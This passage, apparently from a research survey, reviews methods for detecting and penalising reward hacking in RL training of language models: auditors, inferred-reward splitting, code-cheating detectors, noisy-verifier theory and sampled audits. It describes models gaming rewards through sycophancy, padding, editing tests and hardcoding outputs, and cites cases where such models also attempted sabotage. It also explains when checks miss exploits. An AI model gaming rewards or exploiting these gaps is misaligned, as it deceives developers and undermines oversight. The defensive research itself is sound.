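| Auditor | AUC, sycophancy | Sycophancy (%) | AUC, coding | Gaming rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
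| Full method | 0.82 | 36.4 | 0.84 | 18.4 |
| Classification loss only | 0.77 | 40.6 | 0.78 | 26.2 |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.73 | 44.2 | 0.75 | 34.8 |
| No projection head | 0.72 | 45.5 | 0.73 | 37.9 |
| Frozen encoder only | 0.70 | 47.8 | 0.71 | 42.6 |

Lower AUCs consistently went with more remaining exploitation. In coding, a decrease of 0.13 in the AUC went with more than twice as much gaming. The AUC may not account for the whole difference, because it depends only on how the auditor ranks responses, while the gate uses the probabilities themselves. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged but, with γ = 2, would cut every gated reward to a quarter of its value.

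### Exploits from a different task

An auditor trained on one kind of exploit may meet another. Beigi and colleagues tested each auditor on the tasks that it had not learnt from, again with Llama-2-7B:

| Auditor trained on | AUC, sycophancy | Sycophancy (%) | AUC, coding | Gaming rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 38.4 | 0.58 | 48.2 |
| Length | 0.75 | 42.1 | 0.55 | 51.6 |
| Coding | 0.62 | 54.8 | 0.84 | 19.6 |

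A detector trained on length exploits helps reduce sycophancy, and one trained on sycophancy cuts the average summary from 347 tokens under PPO to 178. The two kinds of exploit occupy nearly the same region of the reward model's feature space, while code gaming forms a separate cluster.

Transfer to coding is weak. The sycophancy auditor reduced the gaming rate from 61.3% to 48.2%, but PPO with a KL penalty reached 48.5% without a detector. The length auditor did slightly worse than PPO with a KL penalty. As with bounded rewards, some of the reduction may occur only because the KL penalty has more relative weight when rewards are smaller.

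An auditor trained on all three tasks reduced sycophancy to 39.2% and gaming to 21.4%, almost as low as the specialised auditors did. A single detector can therefore detect several exploits if its training data include examples of each. It would be less reliable against an exploit that neither the developer nor the generator had found.

### Splitting an inferred reward

A developer may also have a model that has already learnt to exploit its reward model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out from such a model's responses what its training rewarded. The method needs only samples from the model before and after reinforcement learning, not the original reward model.

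For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the original. A new network gives each response an inferred reward R and learns to pick out the trained model's response. The probability that it assigns to response i is

exp(R(i)) / sum of exp(R(j)) over all five responses

With perfect learning, the inferred reward R equals the natural logarithm of the factor by which training changed a response's probability, plus a constant for the prompt. A response that became 7.4 times as likely would have an inferred reward 2 points higher than a response to the same prompt whose probability stayed the same. The inferred reward is therefore high for everything training encouraged, whether good or exploitative.

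To separate the two, the researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that takes the features from which the reward model computes its score and expresses them as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry tends to represent something recognisable, such as a refusal phrase or a repeated statement. Because the score is a linear function of the features, it is approximately a sum of one contribution from each entry used.

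A set of known exploitative responses then identifies the suspicious entries. For each entry, the researchers calculate

(average contribution on exploitative responses − usual average) / usual standard deviation

An entry counts as exploitative if its average contribution on exploitative responses is positive and more than 2 standard deviations above its usual contribution. Suppose a "restatement" entry usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and contributes 0.5 on exploitative responses. That is a rise of 3 standard deviations, so the entry counts as exploitative. A "helpfulness" entry that rises from 2.0 to 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8, rises by only 0.5 standard deviations and stays in the clean part, even though it contributes far more reward.

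Beigi and colleagues compare four ways to use the split. The policy can train on the clean part alone, or on the clean part minus a multiple of the exploitative part. It can also maximise the clean part while an adjustable penalty keeps the average exploitative part below a limit. The fourth method avoids reinforcement learning and uses the least compute. The model writes several responses to each prompt and learns to imitate the best one, provided its exploitative part is small.

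The experiments covered three kinds of exploitation. One used a gold reward, one concerned length, and one concerned refusals of harmless requests. In this table, the gap is the training reward minus the gold reward, and the win rate compares responses of equal length:

| Method | Gold reward | Gap | Win rate (%) | Refusals of harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
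| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2 | 16.8 |
| Clean part | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| Clean minus exploitative part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
| Ceiling on exploitative part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5 | 8.8 |
| Imitation of selected responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8 | 11.5 |

Subtracting the exploitative part raised the gold reward while lowering the training reward from 5.38 to 4.79, so the policy got less of its reward from exploitation. The rate of appropriate refusals on harmful prompts also rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The imitation method was the weakest of the four on most measures but had the highest win rate at equal length.

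As a detector, the exploitative part of the inferred reward had an AUC of 0.91 in the gold-reward setting, 0.88 in the length setting and 0.86 in the refusal setting. A very simple rule based on length alone reached 0.79 in the length setting, so the gain over it was modest. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled exploits. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them requires knowing what the exploitation looks like, and that the repair begins only after a flawed training run.

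IR³ and Adversarial Reward Auditing share several researchers, but their experiments use different methods, so neither replicates the other. Independent work supports the general idea of training against a detector, but it was done in coding environments where the reward comes from tests.

### Detectors in coding environments

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on a policy's internal features as it wrote code. Their dataset contains 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. Each attempt consists of a first program and up to two revisions. In some problems the policy could edit the tests as well as its solution. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts, looking for altered tests, hardcoded outputs and similar shortcuts.

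The choice of labels made an unexpectedly large difference. One set marked every shortcut, including those that failed, while the other marked only successful exploits, in which the policy used a shortcut, passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. When the policy could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits recognised such exploits well, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.99. But for shortcuts in general, their AUCs ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually scored honest attempts as more suspicious than shortcuts. Detectors trained on all shortcuts reached AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00.

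A detector trained only on high-scoring exploits, like those Adversarial Reward Auditing collects, may miss unsuccessful versions of the same behaviour. This matters more for a penalty than for a gate. A low-scoring response has little reward for a gate to remove, but a penalty could discourage a failed shortcut before the policy finds a version that works.

A shortcut may occupy only a few words of a long program. One of the detectors in Jiang and colleagues' study therefore scores each token and averages the eight highest scores. If 8 tokens out of 600 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average over all tokens is 0.07, but the average of the top eight is 5. The most accurate version combines this detector with others and with simple properties of the finished files. It reached an AUC of 0.997 when comparing attempts at the same problem and added only 8 milliseconds of computation.

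That accuracy is partly due to the exploits being easy to see. Where the policy could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved changing them. GPT-5.4 also had access to some of the detector's inputs when it assigned the labels, so the detector may have learnt to predict that model's judgement from the same information. The labels seem sound, since a human audit assisted by a language model confirmed 97% of a sample of 305.

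Using the detector as a penalty in GRPO reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, while the policy kept producing honest, correct solutions. The main training comparison used a simpler detector than the one with the 0.997 AUC. The detector also read the policy's own features, which change during training, whereas Beigi and colleagues' auditor reads a reward model that stays fixed. Jiang and colleagues report that their detector remained accurate as the policy changed, though not every detector does.

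*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* extends the comparison beyond code by training Qwen3-4B both in a coding environment with tests that the model could overwrite and in medical conversations with a reward that partly favoured sycophancy. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment without the loophole, with no significant increase in reward hacking. However, results varied between training runs, and imperfect detection remained a problem.

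Discouraging exploits in training may also affect behaviour in other settings. When Beigi and colleagues trained their generator only to exploit coding rewards, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a more serious spread in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its models, where the rewards came from tests rather than a learned reward model. Models that learnt to cheat on the tests also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users in other settings. Preventing the cheating was one of three remedies that worked, so a detector that stops an exploit early may prevent more harm than the exploit would cause.

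## How accurate a check must be when its errors are random

A check with an AUC of 0.82 can miss about a quarter of exploitative responses and flag about a quarter of legitimate ones. A penalty based on it may still stop exploitation, depending on the error rates, the size of the penalty and how much the exploit raises the reward. Whether the penalty is enough is easiest to calculate when the errors are random, meaning that every exploitative response has the same chance of being missed and every legitimate response has the same chance of being flagged.

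### The break-even condition

Suppose an exploitative response scores G points more than a legitimate one, and each flag costs P points. On average, exploitative responses lose TPR × P and legitimate ones lose FPR × P. The exploitative response's lead therefore shrinks from G to

G − (TPR − FPR) × P

The difference TPR − FPR is *Youden's index*, J. Exploitation has no net benefit when J × P exceeds G. The table applies this condition to an exploit that earns 2 extra points. The last column gives the standard deviation of a legitimate response's loss.

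| TPR | FPR | J | Break-even penalty | Average loss of a legitimate response | Spread of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | none | – | – |

A larger penalty can make up for a weak check as long as J is positive. When J is zero, both kinds of response lose the same amount on average, whatever the penalty. When J is negative, the penalty favors exploitation. With a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.5, a penalty of 10 raises the exploit's average lead from 2 points to 3.

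Large penalties interfere with learning from legitimate responses mainly by adding random noise to their rewards. The average loss does little harm because it also lowers the baseline. In the third row, two equally good answers can end up 10 points apart because the check happened to flag one of them. If good and mediocre answers differ by 1 point, the policy needs many more examples to learn the difference. Averaging the check's noise down to the same level takes about 33 times as many responses in the third row as in the second.

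By the same arithmetic, a check that examines only a tenth of the responses has a tenth of the J and needs ten times the penalty. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%, which correspond to J values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 if each monitor is equally accurate on both kinds of response.

Suppose all scores are positive and a gate reduces flagged rewards to zero. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, exploitative responses keep 20% of their reward on average and legitimate ones keep 90%, so exploitation earns more only if its score is more than 4.5 times the legitimate one. With the weaker check in the third row, this threshold falls to 1.5 times, and the developer cannot make the gate any harsher. Screening removes exploitation's advantage only if the TPR is 100%, because exploitative responses that the check misses still outscore legitimate ones. Otherwise, screening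 only slows the spread of exploits. With a TPR of 0.8, a rare exploit spreads about a fifth as fast as it would without screening.

### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are correct, called *precision*, also depends on how common exploitation is. If a share s of responses is exploitative, then

precision = s × TPR / (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR)

For a check with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, 1,000 responses give:

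| Share exploitative | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 1 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| 40% | 360 | 30 | 92% | 40 |

The check is equally good in all three rows, with a J of 0.85. The break-even condition doesn't depend on s, so a penalty that deters an exploit when s is 40% also deters it when s is 1%, even though 85% of the flags are then wrong. A developer who reads a sample of early flags and finds mostly good answers might switch the check off just when it could keep the exploit rare.

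Low precision matters when the developer treats a flag as proof. If the developer used the early flags as examples of bad answers for retraining the reward model, most of the labels would be wrong. Low precision also means that many updates contain only false flags. When 1% of responses are exploitative, about 92% of groups of eight contain no exploit, and in about a third of those groups the check flags at least one legitimate response. In these falsely flagged groups the penalty can only do harm, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify even a small penalty.

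Late in a run that has gone wrong, most flags are correct, but more of the unflagged responses are exploitative (about 6.6% in the last row, compared with 0.1% in the first). Falling precision can be a sign that a penalty is working, because precision falls as exploitation becomes rarer.

The check is also hard to evaluate when exploits are rare. To find 50 exploitative responses for estimating the TPR, a developer would have to label about 5,000 random responses if 1% of responses are exploitative, but only 125 if 40% are.

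### A theory of noisy verifiers

Most research on random errors in the reward concerns *verifiers*, programs or models that mark an answer right or wrong. The verifier's verdict is the whole reward there, with no learned reward model for it to correct. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether a verifier's mistakes only slow training or also change its final result.

In this literature, a false positive is a wrong answer that is accepted, which corresponds to an exploit that the check misses. J is the same under either convention, because the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted equals the check's TPR minus its FPR.

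Their model treats a single prompt as a choice between a correct and a wrong answer. The policy gives the wrong one with probability p. The verifier accepts correct answers at one fixed rate and wrong answers at another, so their average rewards differ by J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the average difference in advantage J/σ. For small updates, the probability of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

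−η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. The last factor is largest when the policy is right half the time, and vanishes when it is always right or always wrong. Only J can change the sign of the expression, which gives three regimes:

- If J is positive, wrong answers decline towards zero.
- If J is zero, training has no direction and the policy drifts.
- If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

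When J is positive, each update improves the policy on average, as long as the policy sometimes gives a correct answer at the start. Random errors then make the improvement smaller but cannot reverse it, so a policy that trains long enough reaches the same endpoint as one trained with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues, who describe this effect, estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

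The slowdown varies with the share of wrong answers, because σ also depends on the verifier's errors. If the verifier errs equally often in both directions and J is 0.5, the formula gives exactly half the normal speed when half the answers are wrong, but only a third of the normal speed when a tenth are wrong. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier accepts every correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it rejects some.

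Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, with five runs of 1,410 steps in each condition. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
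|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results clearly support the boundary at J = 0. The collapse below it may be exaggerated, because the training code gave no reward to responses over the length limit, and failing policies may write more of those. The evidence that noisier runs eventually reach the same endpoint as less noisy ones is weaker. The noisier runs were still well behind after two passes through the data, and Rad and colleagues remain agnostic about where those runs would finish.

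The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones, as the formula predicts for a weak policy. When the policy gets a prompt right 12.8% of the time, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces many undeserved rewards and a large σ. Learning is about 2.3 times as fast with the other verifier, which errs only by rejecting correct answers. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same ordering in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Its average score over six benchmarks was 48.4 with a clean verifier, 47.8 when the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of wrong ones.

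A KL penalty, which is standard in RLHF, changes the theory's conclusion. Training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference model, and a lower J weakens the push. With a strong KL penalty, the improvement over the reference model is proportional to J/σ, so noise lowers final performance as well as training speed.

### Errors shared by a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they randomly chose whether to flip every test result for all 16 responses in the group.

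Averaged over two late evaluations, the clean runs scored 0.890. Runs with up to 20% of groups flipped stayed within 1 point of that, and runs with 30% flipped scored 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. But at flip rates of 40% and 50%, which correspond to a J of 0.2 and 0, the best scores were 8 and 30 points below the clean runs'.

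Flipping a whole group is a mild error. It reverses every advantage, so at a flip rate f the average update is 1 − 2f times the clean one, and this factor equals J. Flipping individual responses can change their order within the group. At a 10% flip rate, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual flips and to 0.891 with whole-group flips, although the 0.864 figure is based on only two runs. A check that judges each response separately is likely to make this more damaging kind of error.

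Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. Each cell is the best score from a single setting, and nearly all come from one run:

| Passes turned into failures | 5% of failures turned into passes | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
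| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The grid can't show which kind of error does more harm, because the errors again apply to a whole group. If the code turns only the passes into failures, all responses fail, and if it turns only the failures into passes, all responses pass. The advantages are zero in both cases. Swapping the two error rates therefore makes essentially no difference to training, and the gaps of up to 2.6 points between mirrored cells reflect variation between single runs. Even the bottom right cell, where J is zero, is far above the untrained model's 0.487, probably in large part because a penalty for leaving out the code block was exempt from the noise.

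Replacing the tests with AI judges gave less reassuring results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, though both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results. With the smaller judge, the training reward kept rising while the score on real tests fell, a pattern typical of overoptimisation. Each judge had only one run, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim that training tolerates persistent errors.

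### Wrong programs that pass real tests

Real tests repeat their errors instead of drawing new ones at random, so a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in an experiment whose main analyses were fixed in advance. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Both used the same model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B), the same 250 problems and the same five random seeds.

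After 400 steps, the policies trained on the weak tests had received 8.37 points more training reward, but they scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 new problems graded with the larger type of test suite. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set beforehand.

The average doesn't show that some of the extra reward went to wrong programs. Of the rewarded programs, 8.8% passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and found that 48% were actually wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. The failures were concentrated on problems that a quick audit before training had marked as leaky, where 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger tests, compared with 2% on the rest.

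The share of such programs did not grow. It also stayed flat in 800-step runs with two other small models, though one of those tests could easily have missed a modest rise. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang points out that a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO does not favor it when both appear in a group, and G in the break-even condition is zero. In about 12% of groups with a passing program, every passing program was wrong, so training reinforced only errors.

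These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems. The policies also had little chance to learn a general trick. In the largest set of repeated errors on one problem, all 55 wrong programs were different.

### Where the verifier studies agree

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while the serious failures come from false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. It places Zhang's leaky tests between these two cases, because their errors were persistent but the policy could not exploit them. These distinctions explain why some papers call imperfect verifiers good enough while others call noisy data destructive.

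Models vary a lot in how well they tolerate random errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower progress. Another study, with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points.

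The prediction for J = 0 has an exception too. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the model saw the benchmark during pretraining. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so this problem could affect much of the evidence.

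The advice on which error to avoid is also unsettled. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the recommendation to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues say in the revised version of their paper that their grid cannot support such a preference. Rad and colleagues provide better evidence that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones.

### From right-or-wrong rewards to reward model scores

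Nearly all of these studies use rewards for right or wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi mostly exclude learned preference models. Part of the theory still applies to a check on a reward model's scores. Because subtracting the group mean is a linear operation, the break-even formula gives the exact change in average advantages from a randomly applied penalty, whatever the distribution of scores. The formula is only approximate when GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

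Random errors in the scores themselves also tend to average out. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses an AI judge with such errors and notes that an advantage can change sign when the error is about as large as the real difference in quality. If the errors are normally distributed and the group is large, a response whose quality is one standard deviation of the error above the mean gets the right sign 84% of the time, and a response half a standard deviation above gets it 69% of the time. Both are better than chance, so repeated updates still move in the right direction.

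Any positive J is enough in those experiments because the verifier's verdict is the only reward. A check on a learned reward model must also overcome the bonus that the model already gives the exploit, so J must exceed G/P. If G is 1.5 and P is 3, J must exceed 0.5. A check with a J of 0.4 leaves the exploit a net bonus of 0.3, so exploitation still spreads, at a fifth of its uncorrected rate. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, that bonus multiplies the exploit's odds about 20-fold at the optimum.

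The bonus also varies between exploitative responses, and training favours those with the largest. With a J of 0.7, a penalty of 3 removes 2.1 points on average, which deters exploits that gain 1 point but not those that gain 4. A developer therefore has to set the penalty by the largest bonus the policy might find, which is hard to know in advance. Bounding the reward solves this part of the problem. If a sigmoid keeps every reward between 0 and 1, the bonus G cannot exceed 1, so any penalty above 1/J deters exploitation. With a J of 0.5, the penalty must be above 2.

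This guarantee depends on the errors being random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that J predicts training poorly when a verifier's errors follow a pattern in the responses. A check with an overall J of 0.85 can have a J of zero for one kind of exploit, in which case no penalty based on that check will deter that exploit.

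## Auditing a sample of responses with a more reliable judge

A penalty can't prevent an exploit that the check never flags. A stronger model, a person who investigates the answer, or a program that runs the code may still detect it, but all of these can take far more time or money than scoring with a reward model. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need 12,800 hours. *Features as Rewards* (2026) puts the web searches of an AI judge at $35 per thousand, so one search per response would cost about $2,700. A developer who can't examine every response this way can audit a sample.

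In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They prove that no analysis of the prompts, responses and rewards recorded in training is guaranteed to identify the wrong answers, or to make them rarer without also making correct ones rarer. That record looks the same whichever accepted answers are wrong, so some outside judgement is necessary. The proof treats every accepted answer as possibly wrong. A developer who already knows what some exploits look like has information from outside the record, and a trained detector uses it. An audit can supply such information about exploits that nobody has described yet.

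### Which responses to audit

If 10 of 1,000 responses are exploitative and the budget allows 100 audits, random selection finds one exploit on average. It doesn't systematically overlook any particular kind of exploit, but it usually misses rare ones. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how common exploitation is, which the other methods don't give without extra weighting.

Auditing the highest-scoring responses finds exploits that earn a large bonus but misses those that lift a very bad response to an average score. In Beigi and colleagues' coding task, nearly all the highest-scoring responses were exploitative, so few audits would be wasted, but in their sycophancy task about 3 in 10 would be.

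Auditing the responses with the most uncertain scores finds strange text and good answers in an unfamiliar style. It misses padding and flattery when all the reward models overrate them by similar amounts.

A lightweight detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% would flag about 107 of the 1,000 responses, 8 of them exploitative, and miss two other exploitative responses. Using all 100 audits on flagged responses would find seven or eight exploits. If the two missed responses are of a kind that the detector can't detect, auditing only flagged responses will never find that kind, however common it becomes.

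Auditing a mixture of flagged and unflagged responses covers that gap while finding only slightly fewer known exploits. With 80 audits of flagged responses and 20 random audits of the rest, the developer finds about six of the known exploits. The developer will probably miss an unknown exploit while it is rare, but once it makes up 5% of the unflagged responses, the random audits will turn up one example per batch on average.

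The developer can also use the prompt to select which responses to audit. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how often a wrong one passed the weak tests. This rate predicted which problems would later produce wrongly rewarded programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The method worked because the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, so it would miss an exploit that the policy discovers only during training.

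### The penalty that a sampled audit needs

If the developer audits a random share q of responses and subtracts P from each one that fails, an exploit that earns G extra points stops paying only when

q × (TPR − FPR) × P > G

With G = 2, q = 0.1 and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, P must exceed 25. If the developer audited every response, P would only need to exceed 2.5.

The larger penalty makes updates erratic. Only 1% of legitimate responses now receive it, but those lose 25 points, so the standard deviation of the penalty across legitimate responses rises from 0.75 to about 2.5. If good and mediocre answers differ by 1 point, one wrongly penalized response outweighs many correct comparisons. Training code also often scales down unusually large gradients, which weakens the penalty in the updates where it applies.

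The policy-gradient update includes only penalties that were actually applied, so when the audit skips an exploitative response, the update reinforces that response in full. Large, rare fines can deter people, who hear about them and anticipate them, but the update has no equivalent of that anticipation. With a 9% chance of being caught, about ten exploitative responses go unpunished for each one the audit catches. If 1% of the responses in a batch of 256 are exploitative, the audit catches one about every four steps.

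GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which limits how negative an advantage can become and can make the penalty almost useless. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at about −2.5 for a group of eight. (It is slightly further from zero if the code uses the other common formula for the standard deviation.) If one exploitative response scores above seven equally good ones, its advantage is +2.5 when the audit misses it and −2.5 when the audit catches it, whatever the size of the penalty. The average advantage is negative only if the audit catches the response more than half the time. At a 9% catch rate, the average is about +2.

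### An experiment with limited audits

Li and colleagues tested several ways of using audits in two coding environments where the ordinary reward came from weak tests. In the LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B could pass by writing its own test function, which the grader ran. The audit ran the real tests. Training started from a policy that already cheated in 24% of its responses and continued for 40 steps.

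A response that passed the weak tests received 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. A cheating response that the audit caught received −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. This table gives the share of cheating responses in the last ten steps, with the budget as a share of the responses that passed:

| Method | Budget | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 53% |
| Random responses | 33% | 46–56% |
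| Whole groups in random order | 33% | 36–52% |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 33% | near 0 |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 20% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 10% | 40–45% |
| The same, with −11.5 for caught cheating | 10% | 7.9%, and rising |
| The same, with corrections scaled up 3.1 times | 10% | 0.04% |

The break-even condition explains why random audits failed. Cheating earned 3 points more than an ordinary failure, and being caught lowered the reward by 6. With a third of the passes audited, the average loss was 2 points, so cheating still earned 1 point more on average than an ordinary failure.

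Auditing groups with few passes works better than auditing random groups because an uncaught exploit gets the largest advantage there. In a group of 16, the only response to pass has an advantage of 3.75, while each of twelve passing responses has an advantage of 0.56. Cheating was also more common in groups with few passes. In the first five steps, 55 to 63% of audits found a cheating response, compared with 44 to 46% when groups were chosen at random. As cheating disappeared, fewer responses passed, which reduced the audit budget, so the method used about half as many audits as random selection.

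The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups to audit. When caught responses received the same 0.5 points as an ordinary failure, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%. When they received −2.5 points, the same audit reduced cheating to 0.04%. If every passing response in a group cheated, giving them 0.5 points makes all the rewards in that group equal. The update then neither encourages nor discourages cheating there, while training continues to reinforce exploits in the unaudited groups.

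The run with the heavier penalty of −11.5 at the 10% budget could mislead a developer. Cheating fell to 2% halfway through, then rose again and averaged 10% over the last five steps. When the researchers continued training with a fresh optimiser, cheating reached 45% within ten steps.

A developer might be able to predict such failures. For 39 runs, Li and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts and each run's starting policy to calculate the total advantage that an audit method would leave on cheating responses. The sign of this total correctly predicted the outcome in 33 runs. But the calculation requires a reliable verdict on every passing response in the sample, and the size of the total did not predict which of two methods would work better.

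Reward model scores have no clear line between pass and fail, so the closest equivalent to auditing passing responses would be to audit those that score far above the rest of their group, rather than those with the highest scores overall. The experiment did not test this, and it covered only short training runs of models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

### Correcting the score

An audit can also replace the reward model's score instead of triggering a penalty. Let r be the reward model's score and y the auditor's score on the same scale. Simply substituting y for r in a tenth of cases would remove only a tenth of the average error. The developer can make up for the unaudited responses by enlarging the correction:

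- r′ = r + (y − r)/q if the audit covers the response
- r′ = r otherwise

The corrected reward averages r + q × (y − r)/q, which equals y, so it is unbiased relative to the auditor's score even if the reward model is very poor. The developer doesn't need to know G or choose P, and a response that the reward model scored correctly keeps the same reward if it is audited.

The disadvantage is the variance, (y − r)² × (1 − q)/q. For an exploit that the reward model overrates by 2 points:

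| Audit rate | Change if audited | Standard deviation of the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2 | 0 |
| 50% | −4 | 2.0 |
| 25% | −8 | 3.5 |
| 10% | −20 | 6.0 |
| 1% | −200 | 19.9 |

At a 10% audit rate, the average over 36 such responses still has a standard deviation of 1 point.

The audit rate can vary between responses if the correction uses each response's own probability of being audited. If flagged responses have a 50% chance of an audit and the rest have a 5% chance, the standard deviation for the same error is 2 points for a flagged response and 8.7 for an unflagged one. Every response needs some chance of an audit, because if the developer never audits unflagged responses, the errors in their rewards remain.

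Li and colleagues tried this weighting in Countdown-Code, their second environment, auditing 28% of passing responses. In their version, the corrected reward averaged to the penalty for caught cheating instead of the response's true reward. Without division by the standard deviation, the weighting reduced cheating to below 1%, but the final policies solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than policies trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes first. Auditing every passing response gave about the same accuracy as auditing those groups first, so the full audit's average update did not lower accuracy. The researchers attribute the loss to the randomness of the sampled corrections and to how audits were allocated, but they did not establish which part of the randomness was responsible.

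In a single run, cheating remained at 15% when the target reward for cheating responses was that of an ordinary failure, which is their true value. Accurate scoring removes an exploit's advantage over failed attempts but doesn't penalize it further, so on prompts where the policy finds no correct answer, training doesn't favor honest failures over exploits.

Adding the division by the standard deviation left cheating at 19%, also in one run. The division limits the enlarged correction, so the correction no longer makes up for the exploits that the audit missed. For example, if four responses in a group of eight cheat, the other four fail, and the audit catches one cheat, the caught response gets an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught ones still get +0.59.

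A developer can avoid this by calculating the normalised advantages with and without a full audit of the group, then enlarging the difference between them. This method stays unbiased, but in Countdown-Code its accuracy was still 8 to 12 points lower than when the groups with the fewest passes were audited first. Auditing those groups at a higher rate recovered most of the lost accuracy in one run.

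### Cheap labels and a smaller number of reliable ones

Several papers apply related statistical methods to preference labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats an AI judge's preferences as biased observations of human ones and combines them with human labels to correct the bias. In theory, one of its two methods makes the best possible statistical use of the combined data. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a debiasing technique from causal inference to cheap synthetic labels for diffusion models, which generate images. Its reported results match or exceed those of training on human labels alone.

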